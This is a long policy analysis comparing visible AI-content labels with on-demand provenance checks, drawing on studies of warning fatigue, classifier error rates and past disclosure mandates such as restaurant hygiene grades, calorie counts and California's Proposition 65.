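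However, the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that the gap between 30% and 53% may be too narrow. Many participants had probably seen such banners for years, so both groups may have been habituated before the experiment began. The share of banners that people closed without making a choice also rose by about two percentage points a day. Farronato and colleagues think this happened because participants were losing interest in the study, which is plausible, but people tired of banners would do the same.

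Irfan also considers the behaviour of people who always accept cookies consistent with fatigue. In slides from a conference talk, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that 45% of users habitually accept cookies, 18% habitually reject them and 37% decide site by site. Their model treats these habits as preferences, but a steady habit could come from either preference or fatigue. AI labels pose the same problem, since a viewer who ignores the label on a cat video may have noticed it and not cared.

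Banners cover part of the page and take time to deal with (7.3 seconds on average for a plain one), so people have a reason to resent them. A label under a post takes viewers almost no time or effort, which makes it less likely to annoy them but also easy to overlook.

### Tests with AI labels

Researchers do not seem to have followed people's attention to AI labels over weeks or months, so the claim that people will stop noticing these labels rests mainly on the analogies above.

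Two recent laboratory studies give a little direct evidence. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of people reading 12 short news articles, eight of which opened with a notice about AI use. They told participants to read the notice first, but six of the 40 later said that in at least one session they had not noticed or read it. If 15% of people can miss a notice under those conditions, the invented figure of half for the man on the bus may be generous.

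Readers who saw a one-line notice had a total gaze time about 19% longer than those who saw a detailed notice, perhaps because the single line left them wondering about AI's role. This is the opposite of fatigue, but these readers had seen only a handful of notices, came from a research campus and knew a lot about AI. Six of the 34 people in the final analysis said that readers would probably skip the long notices, which they compared to cookie banners or terms of use. Prajod and colleagues call for studies of repeated exposure.

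Mitrevska and colleagues showed people many more labels. Each of their 30 participants saw 240 faces, 160 of them labelled, in a session of about 45 minutes. People still looked at labelled faces differently from unlabelled ones, so the effect did not obviously wear off over 160 labels. But the analysis pools early and late faces, so the average could hide a decline during the session. Participants also kept their heads on a rest, looked at each face for four seconds and then judged whether AI had made it, which gave them a reason to keep reading the labels.

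A platform could answer much of this question by randomly varying how many labels users see and measuring, some weeks later, how many users noticed a particular label. The TikTok data on likes could also help, since the 7 to 8% loss of likes on disclosed posts should shrink over time if viewers stop noticing labels.

### When most posts have a label

Dilution needs no psychology, because the arithmetic applies even to a viewer who reads every label. The probability that a labelled post is deceptive is

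share of all posts that are deceptive and labelled ÷ share of all posts that are labelled.

Suppose 2% of posts are deceptive and all of them are labelled. If a broad rule puts labels on 40% of all posts, 5% of labelled posts are deceptive (0.02 ÷ 0.40). If a narrower rule labels only 8% of posts, the figure is 25%. Under the broad rule, 19 out of 20 labelled posts are harmless, so a sensible viewer will soon stop treating the label as a reason for caution. Critics make a similar complaint about the chemical warnings that California's Proposition 65 requires.

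These figures make both rules look more effective than they are, because people who want to deceive avoid labels. The second row of the table shows the results if only a third of deceptive posts have a label, which is close to the audited rate for deepfakes, and every honest post that the rule covers still has one.

| Chance that a labelled post is deceptive | Broad rule (honest labelled posts are 38% of the feed) | Narrow rule (6% of the feed) |
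|---|---|---|
| **All deceptive posts have labels** | 5% | 25% |
| **A third of deceptive posts have labels** | 1.7% | 10% |

Under the broad rule, a labelled post is now slightly less likely to be deceptive than the average post (1.7% against 2%), so readers would be wrong to take the label as a warning. Under the narrow rule, a labelled post is still five times as likely as the average post to be deceptive.

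Medical software shows how professionals react to low figures like these. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that 28 of 382 reviewed medication alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share for all alerts may be higher. But a doctor who sees that many irrelevant alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant.

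The share of posts with labels is still well below 40% in the places that auditors have examined. The highest share the Maastricht and St. Gallen team found for risky subjects was 19%, on Instagram. But the share could rise quickly. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites a count by Kapwing, a video-editing company, in which more than half of the posts were AI content. Labelling all of that AI content would reduce the 5% in the example to less than 4%.

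EU law limits label dilution by requiring hidden marks on a broad range of AI-generated content but visible labels on only a narrow range. China's measures produce more labels because they cover any AI-generated content that users publish. YouTube falls in between. In May 2026 it switched its labels from sensitive subjects to all photorealistic AI content, which catches more fakes but also labels many harmless scenes.

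A narrow rule is harder to apply. Software can detect a watermark, but somebody must judge whether the picture would falsely appear authentic, and the trained coders in the audit initially disagreed about that for 16% of posts. A platform that wants to avoid such judgements can label every watermarked picture, which is easy and gives the same figures as the broad rule.

The public may also prefer the broad rule. Rijsbosch and colleagues note earlier findings that users would like to see all AI-generated content on social media labelled. This makes sense if they want to know where content came from. A correct label identifies AI content just as well on 40% of posts as on 8%, so someone who avoids AI art loses nothing when labels multiply. Labels become less effective as they multiply only when they are meant as warnings. A single notice can't serve both purposes well, which is an argument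 for a plain label on AI content in general and a more conspicuous one on realistic depictions of events.

### Wrong labels

A label on a real photograph is false, unlike one on a harmless AI picture, which is true but unhelpful. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other settings showing that false alarms make people respond less to later alarms. This is less clear for AI labels. Focus groups expected it to happen, but participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment kept relying on labels that were often wrong. Half of the labels in Mitrevska and colleagues' study were wrong, but people's brain responses still depended on them.

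These results may be less reassuring than they look, because an error can damage viewers' trust only if they discover it, and neither experiment included anything like finding a label on one's own photograph. On a real platform, the people who took a picture are best placed to spot a false label on it, and they can tell their followers, as Meta's users did when "Made with AI" appeared on their work.

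Small changes in accuracy greatly change how often this happens. In the earlier example with 61% coverage, where platforms wrongly labelled 1% of genuine posts, about one label in 27 was wrong. If they wrongly labelled 5%, about one label in six would be wrong. A platform that uses a more sensitive classifier to find more unmarked fakes could therefore make its labels much less trustworthy.

### Can labels survive fatigue?

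Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. In the app-store experiment, the varying notice prevented about two-thirds of the fall in compliance. Applying this to AI labels is awkward because viewers learn a symbol by seeing it look the same each time. The EU has designed a common icon for that reason, and Irfan wants labels to follow standard patterns that independent researchers have tested. A platform could partly meet both aims by keeping the words and icon the same while varying the colour or the way the label appears. But if labels jiggled or zoomed on 40% of posts, viewers would soon find them very irritating.

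Showing fewer labels may work better. In the app-store experiment, the odds that a student would heed a risky notice roughly doubled after a day or more without one, although the estimate is imprecise. A narrow labelling rule would give viewers more such breaks and also reduce dilution. The 2026 review of medical software lists a similar remedy, grading alerts by severity so that the serious ones stand out. So far, only single-site studies have shown that hospitals can do this.

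Defenders of broad labelling can also argue that labels are useful even if most viewers ignore them. Researchers can count labels to measure how much AI content a platform recognises, as the audits did. TikTok writes its label into downloaded files, where the next platform can read it. These are good reasons to keep a record of AI origin, but a machine-readable mark would work equally well, so they do little to justify a visible notice.

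A better defence is that a visible label is still there when somebody wants it. The man on the bus may ignore labels all morning, then look for one just before forwarding the flood clip to his sister in the town. In effect, he would be checking on demand, with almost no effort and no tool or upload. Researchers haven't tested how often people look back like this, and Vance and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their students overlooked or disregarded notices at the moment of decision.

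Software could also act on labels so that viewers don't have to. A platform could let people choose once to hide AI-generated posts, or to see a full-screen notice only when a labelled video concerns a disaster or an election. For cookie consent, Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser-wide privacy setting would be worth $3.70 more per user per week than even the best banner on every site, mostly because it saves time. AI labels take no clicks, so a filter would save much less time, but its response would not weaken as labels multiply.

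If only 33% of AI content were labelled, a filter that relies on labels would hide that third and leave the rest in a feed that the user now believes is free of AI. The unlabelled flood clip would get through, and it would probably be more convincing to someone who had asked not to see AI videos.

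## What happened when other fields made disclosure compulsory?

No law on AI labels has been in force long enough to show its lasting effects, but compulsory disclosure in other fields has a longer record. Some governments make restaurants post hygiene grades, food chains print calorie counts, businesses warn about chemicals, and advisers and online creators reveal who pays them. The results range from modest gains to harm, and two influential accounts of mandated disclosure explain these results differently.

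### Two accounts of mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). A mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right fact, the discloser complies, and the recipient notices the information, understands it and makes a better decision because of it. As with the flood clip, moderate losses at each step leave little effect at the end. Legislators also keep adding notices because each one seems like a small burden, but nobody can attend to them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording would solve these problems.

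Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They think a mandate works when people use the disclosed fact to make a choice, and disclosers notice those choices and improve what they offer. The fact therefore has to matter to a decision people already make, reach them as they make it and be easy to compare. Disclosers must also be able to improve. Their model case was restaurant grading in Los Angeles.

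Redesigning AI labels will achieve little if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, but good design could make a large difference if Fung, Graham and Weil are right and AI labels can meet the other conditions.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grades in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but diners had not seen the results.

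In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared records from before and after the rule took effect in January 1998 and found that grading raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the rule, a restaurant's score did not affect its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. They also estimated that grading cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

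The hospital result was the strongest evidence, because lenient inspectors can raise scores even if kitchens are no cleaner. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene had really improved. The result also influenced governments. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading after the study, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

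Ho and colleagues found that the illness result did not hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and saw that illness was already falling when grading began, following a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades, they found nearly the same apparent effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

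Jin and Leslie (2019), the original researchers, defended their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They reported that illness fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect.

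The critics have the better argument. Spillovers could explain the pattern only if grades had helped counties without them about as much as they helped Los Angeles. Without the illness result, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both.

The revenue result still suggests that diners used the grades, and later work supports this. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. This fits *Full Disclosure* well, because the information reached people while they were choosing where to eat.

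### Calorie counts on menus

In the United States, chains with at least 20 locations have had to show calories on menus since May 2018. England introduced a similar rule in April 2022 for food businesses with 250 or more employees.

The best estimate of how calorie labels affect diners comes from *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools health research. Across 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people, labels cut the calories people selected by 1.8%, or 11 kilocalories (kcal) from a 600-kcal meal. Eight studies suggested that people also ate 35 kcal less, but Cochrane has little confidence in that figure because most of those studies were short laboratory tests.

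Studies of England's calorie labelling law found no clear change. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) analysed purchases that a panel of about 7,500 people recorded in 2022. It compared England with Scotland and Wales, where the law did not apply, and excluded large chains in those two countries because many had added labels anyway.

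This does not contradict Cochrane. People in England bought about 2,350 kcal a week away from home before the law, so a 1.8% cut would be about 42 kcal. The study's margin of error ran from a fall of 471 kcal to a rise of 280, far too wide to detect a change that small. Only about 920 kcal of the weekly total came from the large chains that had to display labels.

*Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling* also reports surveys of 6,578 customers outside 330 English outlets before and after the law took effect. Customers became more likely to notice calorie counts and underestimated the calories in their meals by less, but the calories they bought did not fall significantly. As with AI labels, people learned the disclosed fact but did not change their behaviour much.

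*Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* found a larger effect at an American fast-food franchise. By the end of the study, the average order contained 73 kcal (4.7%) less than it would have without labels. But the effect was shrinking by about 1.2 kcal every four weeks. If that continued, the effect would disappear in under five years. Customers may have stopped responding to the labels, or the company may have countered them with marketing.

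Menus at restaurant chains in England became only slightly lower in calories after calorie labelling became compulsory. Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, found that the average item at 78 chains had 9 kcal (2%) less in 2022 than in 2021. The chains dropped some higher-calorie items and added lighter ones, but the calories in the dishes they kept did not change significantly. The average fell by 103 kcal for burgers and rose by 88 kcal for sandwiches. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened without the law.

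American chains responded similarly to calorie labelling. In *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021) found that items introduced after labelling had 113 fewer calories (about 25%) than items introduced before it. Existing recipes did not change, and neither did the average calorie content across whole menus. When the researchers left out items sold only briefly, the estimated reduction for new items fell to 62 calories and became statistically uncertain.

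Calorie counts meet nearly all the conditions in *Full Disclosure*. They are simple, comparable and visible when people order, and they describe something sellers can change. Their small effect suggests that meeting the conditions makes a response possible but not necessarily large, perhaps because taste, price and habit matter more to diners.

### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries, according to *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), a California Assembly analysis of a bill to reform the law.

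For decades, most warnings under California's Proposition 65 stated only that a chemical known to cause cancer or reproductive harm was present, without naming it or explaining how to avoid it. Since August 2018, the standard warning has had to name at least one chemical and include a yellow triangle and a web address, but many businesses used a shorter version that named no chemical. In December 2024, the state required the shorter version to name one too and gave businesses three years to adapt.

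The penalty for a missing Proposition 65 warning is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). Private individuals can sue in the public interest if they give 60 days' notice and no prosecutor is already pursuing the case. The National Law Review reported that about 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 notices in 2024, up from 4,142 the year before and the most in any year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 by the middle of this year, close to the 2024 pace.

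The average settlement rose from roughly $30,000 in 2022 to $78,000 in 2024, based on Attorney General figures cited in CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a business lobby's case for limiting these lawsuits. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, reported more than 890 settlements worth over $26 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 worth about $101 million in 2024.

This system encourages businesses to warn too often. A company that is unsure whether its product needs a warning can print one for almost nothing or risk a lawsuit. CalChamber argues that warnings on products with negligible risk make shoppers sceptical of all of them. It clearly has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound and matches the earlier arithmetic on labels that cover too much of a feed.

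Enforcement has also produced settlements with little public benefit. In 2012, the Attorney General objected to a settlement because its warnings about benzene from propane tanks would never reach consumers. In 2024, he objected to a settlement with Bumble Bee Foods that allowed mercury exposure to rise without any warning. Courts approved both. CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) records that the reform bill became law on 27 September. As the Senate committee described it in June, the bill requires courts to find that a private settlement is in the public interest, and lets them approve the rest of a settlement while reviewing disputed lawyers' fees.

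Businesses have also won cases on free-speech grounds. In 2025, a federal court permanently barred enforcement of warnings about acrylamide in food because scientists disagree about the risk, and the state appealed, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026, the Attorney General agreed to a judgment in favour of an industry group that had challenged cancer warnings for an ingredient in cosmetics. A compulsory label saying that AI made a picture seems easier to defend than one warning that the picture could mislead people, because whether AI made it is usually a matter of fact.

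Yet Proposition 65 may have made some products safer. The Attorney General says enforcement led companies to reformulate products and significantly cut exposure to lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, ceramic tableware, children's jewellery and other goods. He has a reason to defend the law, and manufacturers had other reasons to remove lead. But the effect is plausible, because a manufacturer that removes the chemical avoids both the warning and the lawsuit. It doesn't depend on shoppers reading the warnings, so neither account of disclosure explains it well.

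### When advisers disclose their conflicts of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make advice worse. Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high.

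Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the researchers disclosed it. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They ended up with less money than people who didn't know, while the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or may feel free to mislead because they have given fair warning. Participants in the experiment could not switch advisers, which is an important remedy. In a later study, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers reject the conflict of interest, and disclosure made them more likely to do so. Disclosure therefore helped when the discloser could remove the problem, as *Full Disclosure* would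 predict.

A creator who has ticked the "AI-generated" box may feel free to make a more deceptive flood clip, though researchers do not seem to have tested this. The incentive to exaggerate is weaker than in the jar experiment, because viewers trust the clip only if they believe someone filmed it, and exaggeration cannot restore that belief.

### Advertising by online creators

EU consumer law requires influencers to make clear when a post is advertising. In February 2024, the European Commission published the results of a sweep in which national authorities checked 576 influencers. The sweep found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. More than a third did not use platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" notice. The authorities selected 358 influencers for further investigation.

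The sweep counted influencers who disclosed consistently, so it does not show that four in five advertisements lacked a notice. It may also understate compliance if the authorities chose accounts they already suspected. Even so, viewers often had no disclosure to read or ignore, because influencers had not followed the rule.

When viewers do see a disclosure, it tends to work as intended. In a 2020 meta-analysis of experiments, Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure helps people recognise advertising and lowers their opinion of the brand and the person promoting it. Influencers avoid disclosing because it removes some of the persuasion that the advertiser is paying for, and they run only a small risk of being caught if they stay silent.

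### How the two accounts fare

Ben-Shahar and Schneider predict the size of the effects better. Calorie labels changed choices by about 2%, Proposition 65 produced far more warnings than shoppers could use, and disclosing conflicts of interest left people worse off. Their account does not explain as well why the Yelp alerts changed diners' intentions or why companies removed chemicals to avoid a warning.

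*Full Disclosure* is better at predicting where a mandate will have any effect. Restaurant grades influenced customers, who were already choosing where to eat, and advisers gave better advice when they could refuse a conflict of interest. But the evidence that restaurant grades, the book's model case, improved health has not held up. The book's cycle also begins only once information is disclosed, and many influencers never disclosed consistently, so enforcement matters as much as design.

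### AI labels feature by feature

| Regime | Fact disclosed | Decision it informs | Who can verify it | Does hiding it pay? | Have suppliers improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hygiene grades** | Graded | Where to eat | Inspectors | Yes, for dirty restaurants | Scores rose, but the health benefit is doubtful |
| **Calorie counts** | Graded | What to order | Laboratories | Yes, for heavy dishes | Slightly, mainly through new items |
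| **Proposition 65** | Yes or no | What to buy | Laboratories | Yes, apart from the risk of lawsuits | Some removed chemicals |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Usually yes or no | Whose advice to follow | Anyone with payment records | Yes | Only when advisers could refuse the conflict |
| **Creators' advertising** | Yes or no | What to buy | Anyone with payment records | Yes | Little sign of it |
| **AI labels** | Usually yes or no | Often none | AI companies, and platforms if a mark survives | Often | Unclear what improvement would mean |

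Diners can use hygiene grades to compare two restaurants, even if neither is perfect. But most AI labels put a lightly retouched photograph in the same category as a fabricated image of a flood. A platform could use C2PA's source types to offer a finer scale.

Most AI labels inform no decision, because the man on the bus isn't choosing between clips the way a diner chooses between restaurants. A label can inform a decision when he is about to forward the flood clip to his sister or decide whether to drive through the town. The Yelp results suggest that a notice belongs in the sharing menu, where he would see it as he decides.

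Checking an intact mark with software costs far less than sending an inspector to a kitchen, but the software can do nothing with an unmarked file. Hygiene grades have the advantage of using public records that others can reuse. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho argues that detailed inspection data lets intermediaries such as Yelp inform consumers better. A newsroom that checks provenance marks plays the same role for its audience.

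Hiding is also easier online. An empty window looks suspicious in a city where every restaurant must post a grade, but much less so where posting is optional. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, posted their grades after only 58% of inspections under a voluntary scheme, and that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than weaker ones. A missing AI label attracts no suspicion, because most genuine posts have no label either.

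The greatest difference is that suppliers in other fields can often fix what they have to disclose. A restaurant can clean its kitchen, and a manufacturer can remove the lead from its products. AI origin is not a defect, so a museum with an AI-made depiction of a Roman harbour has nothing to fix. A publisher that fears the label might hire a photographer, but it might also switch to a generator that leaves no mark. Suppliers in other fields have also responded badly to disclosure. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards on heart surgery reduced welfare because of the way hospitals selected patients.

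Advertising disclosure is the closest match to AI labelling, because both ask creators to disclose a yes-or-no fact that may make people trust them less, often by ticking a box on the same platforms. The sweep therefore suggests that if a labelling rule relies on creators, many of the posts it covers will go unlabelled, even after years in force.

The comparison between advertising disclosure and AI labelling fails in three places. AI generators may leave a mark in a video, so AI content can be labelled even when its creator doesn't disclose it, whereas a payment leaves no trace. An advertisement is always meant to persuade, but knowing that a post is AI-generated doesn't reveal why someone made it. Finally, regulators can pursue the company behind an advertisement because it wants people to find its product. Someone who makes a fake flood video with an open model that doesn't mark its output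 may have no company, contract or customer behind them.

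## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

Both approaches need generators that mark their files, so AI companies pay for marking whichever one a government prefers. The later costs of on-demand verification come from keeping a tool running, while those of labelling come from deciding which posts get a notice and responding to people who object. Few cost figures have been published, and the official ones mostly cover the cost to governments.

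### Marking files and running a tool

In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, Senator Becker says that implementing provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model. He gives this as a reason to extend the marking duty to every public generator, whatever its size, but he gives no figure.

The comparison suits OpenAI or Google, which spend enormous sums on training, much better than it suits small developers. Someone who downloads an open model, adapts it over a weekend and puts it on a public website has spent almost nothing on development. Signing software, a certificate and secure key storage could easily cost that person more than the model did.

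The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act does not cover the cost of the marking duty for generators, which legislators added later.

Marking is mostly a one-off engineering job, but a verification tool needs upkeep. The California act, whose text CalMatters publishes, also requires a company to collect users' comments on how well its tool works and use the relevant ones when it tries to improve it. On-demand verification is cheap partly because few people use it. No company seems to have published what its tool costs to run, but if each check cost one cent, which is only a guess, the 280,000 or so daily checks in Google's Gemini app would cost about $1 million a year.

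A small developer may avoid most of this expense, because California lets a company send users to a compatible third-party tool. But TechNet, a technology industry association, complained in June 2026 that the act's privacy rules restrict the operational data companies need to maintain and improve their tools. The rules that protect the council employee who filmed the flood may therefore make the tool's mistakes harder to fix.

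Companies that license their models to others also have enforcement duties. If a company knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. A licensee that receives a notice must restore compliance or stop using the system, and report which it did within 96 hours. If it does neither, the company must tell the Attorney General. TechNet objected that such rules leave developers to police their customers. However, under the act developers need not monitor or investigate anyone, and those that don't will seldom have anything to report. Ending a licence also does little to control an open model, since other people already have copies on their computers.

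Differences between laws raise costs, even if one marking system can serve both California and the EU. Washington State copied the visible-label option that California has since dropped. Gonzalez reports in the trade publication Compliance Week that Washington plans to start in January and that Oregon and New York may follow. A company could have to maintain a feature for Washington that California required for less than two months.

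Food labelling gives a sense of the possible costs. When the US Department of Agriculture issued its rule on bioengineered food in 2018, it estimated a cost of roughly $570 million to $3.9 billion in the first year and $50 million to $120 million a year after that. Food companies had to find out which ingredients counted as bioengineered and change the packaging of products already on sale. Marking AI-generated files should cost far less per item, because an AI company already knows which files its own generator made and can mark them all with the same code. It will probably also have a large initial cost and a smaller recurring one.

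### Labelling every upload

A platform that labels AI content has to examine every upload, including those that hardly anyone will see. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the Oxford China Policy Lab's study of the first ten months of China's rules, puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. At the same assumed cent per check, checking each video once would cost about $475 million a year. Platforms probably pay much less because they process files in bulk, but their costs rise with the number of uploads, while the cost of an on-demand tool rises only with the number of people who use it.

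Human review costs more than software, and no platform seems to publish what it spends on reviewing AI labels. Rednote, a Chinese social platform with over 9 million posts a day, says it has a "huge human reviewer group" to catch what its software misses. Between January and April 2026 it handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. OCPL's researcher still found many unlabelled AI videos there in early June.

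OCPL argues that Rednote does more than the law requires because its business depends on users believing that they are talking to people. A platform that earns money from traffic may have the opposite incentive. However, in a survey cited in EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, 49% of US adults said they would use social platforms less, or stop, if AI content in their feeds increased. If they meant it, platforms have a commercial reason to find AI content as well as a legal one. They would use much the same software to filter it as to label it.

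Providers can also make money from visible labels by charging for files without them. ByteDance's generator Dreamina puts a visible watermark on pictures and videos made by free users and gives paying subscribers clean files. China's rules allow clean files on request and do not set a price for them. In effect, honest users who can't pay have their work visibly labelled, while a deceiver can avoid the visible label by subscribing. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's service for overseas customers, leaves the watermark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

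Labels take a little of viewers' attention. At a second each, 40 labels a day take 40 seconds, or about four hours a year. Checking the same 40 posts with a tool, at a minute each, would take 40 minutes a day, which helps explain why casual viewers don't do it.

### Wrong labels and appeals

A platform that only reads marks rarely labels genuine content as AI-made. One that also uses a classifier to find unmarked AI content makes this mistake much more often, even if the classifier is good. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 10% of one million uploads are AI-made, it labels 90,000 items correctly and 9,000 wrongly. If only 1% are AI-made, it labels 9,000 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so just over half of its labels are wrong.

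The classifier's error rates are the same in the second case, but there are more genuine items for it to mislabel. At these rates, wrong labels outnumber right ones when less than about 1.1% of uploads are AI-generated, which could be true of a site for working photographers or a group that shares family pictures.

Real classifiers may do worse than this one. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on authentic images that AI had partly edited. The table shows the results if the catch rate falls to 55% and the rate of false flags stays at 1%.

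| AI-made share of uploads | Share of AI items caught | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 90% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| **10%** | 55% | 55,000 | 9,000 | 14% |
| **1%** | 90% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| **1%** | 55% | 5,500 | 9,900 | 64% |

The simplified watermark detector described earlier raised a false alarm on about one unmarked picture in 30,000. At that rate, it would wrongly label about 30 of the 900,000 genuine items in the first row.

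Creators will appeal correct labels as well as wrong ones. Suppose that one in ten of the 9,000 wrongly labelled creators appeals, along with one in fifty of the 90,000 whose labels are correct. These rates are invented, but it is reasonable to expect some dishonest appeals. For every million uploads, reviewers would receive 900 justified appeals and 1,800 unjustified ones, which would take 225 hours at five minutes each. A platform the size of Rednote would need about 250 full-time reviewers for appeals alone.

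Five minutes may not be enough. A photographer can send the original camera file, but someone who wrote a post in a text box often has no evidence that they wrote it. According to OCPL, digital artists in China have had so much trouble with "may contain AI" notices that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove they did the work.

YouTube avoids most of the expense by letting creators dispute most automatic labels themselves in YouTube Studio, its dashboard for uploaders. It does not seem to publish how many do so or how many of them are telling the truth. Those figures would give outsiders some idea of how often the detector is wrong.

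People can also abuse marks to make real content look AI-generated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes how a person could feed a real picture into a generator and get it back unchanged except for an AI watermark. If the river wall really had broken, someone at the council could do this to a resident's genuine photograph and circulate the marked copy. Checking tools would correctly find the watermark, and viewers would wrongly conclude that the photograph was AI-generated.

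### What a wrong label does to a creator

Complaints about wrong labels are easy to find, but they don't show how often platforms mislabel content. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report from August, describes creators who pride themselves on avoiding AI and found AI badges on their work, which they called a "scarlet letter". The report lists TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack as platforms with systems that flag suspected AI content. In China, users of Rednote and Weibo complain that platforms flag posts they wrote themselves, sometimes because the posts followed a popular template.

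Creators whose work is falsely labelled as AI-generated can lose income as well as their followers' goodwill. Some brands forbid AI in the work they commission, so a false label can put a contract at risk. Gao and colleagues found that a few of the 40 platforms they studied restrict how creators make money from AI-generated content, so a classifier's mistake on one of those platforms could directly reduce someone's income.

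EMARKETER advises advertisers to audit how much AI their creators use before and during a campaign, and to dispute incorrect labels. That moves part of the cost of labelling to companies that may never have used AI. It could also lead brands to prefer creators whose style a classifier is unlikely to flag, a drawback that would not appear in anyone's accounts.

OCPL also points out that creators who expect false flags have a reason to use the same tools as deceivers, such as watermark removers, which are sold on the shopping site Taobao and free on GitHub. As more people use them, platforms receive more files without marks and have to rely more on classifiers, which then flag more innocent people.

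Publishers have the separate expense of working out when they need a label. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, identifies four ways publishers may be exempt from the EU's labelling duty. A newspaper that relies on human review of AI-drafted text would be wise to record who reviewed each article, in case a regulator asks. This is little extra work for a large newsroom with an editing system, but a two-person local news site may find it simpler to label everything.

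### People who speak through AI voices

In a 9 June 2026 letter to the Assembly committee, Disability Rights California warned about the effect of AI labels on people who use AI voice tools in place of natural speech with service providers, colleagues or friends. The speaker chooses the words and the tool supplies only the sound, so a label can both misdescribe the speech and reveal a disability.

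The group asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive tools. Becker worried that people would abuse an exemption to avoid disclosure, so he instead amended the bill to make the hidden mark record whether the system was designed mainly as assistive technology. That would have made the description more accurate but the privacy problem worse, because anyone who ran the recording through a checking tool could guess why the speaker had used the system.

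The final act exempts assistive systems until January 2029. After that, the mark will have to include the field that Becker proposed in June, so the legislature has only postponed the problem.

The exemption is also limited to systems designed mainly as assistive technology, so a woman who loses her voice and rebuilds it with an ordinary commercial voice generator does not benefit. The generator must already mark her recordings, and from January a large platform may show its users that AI made the recordings.

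On-demand verification does less harm than a visible label to a speaker who writes her own words and uses software to voice them, because a hidden mark exposes her only to the few people who check rather than to everyone who listens. A more precise label, such as "words by the speaker, voice by software", would describe her speech accurately but still disclose something she may prefer to keep private.

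### The enforcement record so far

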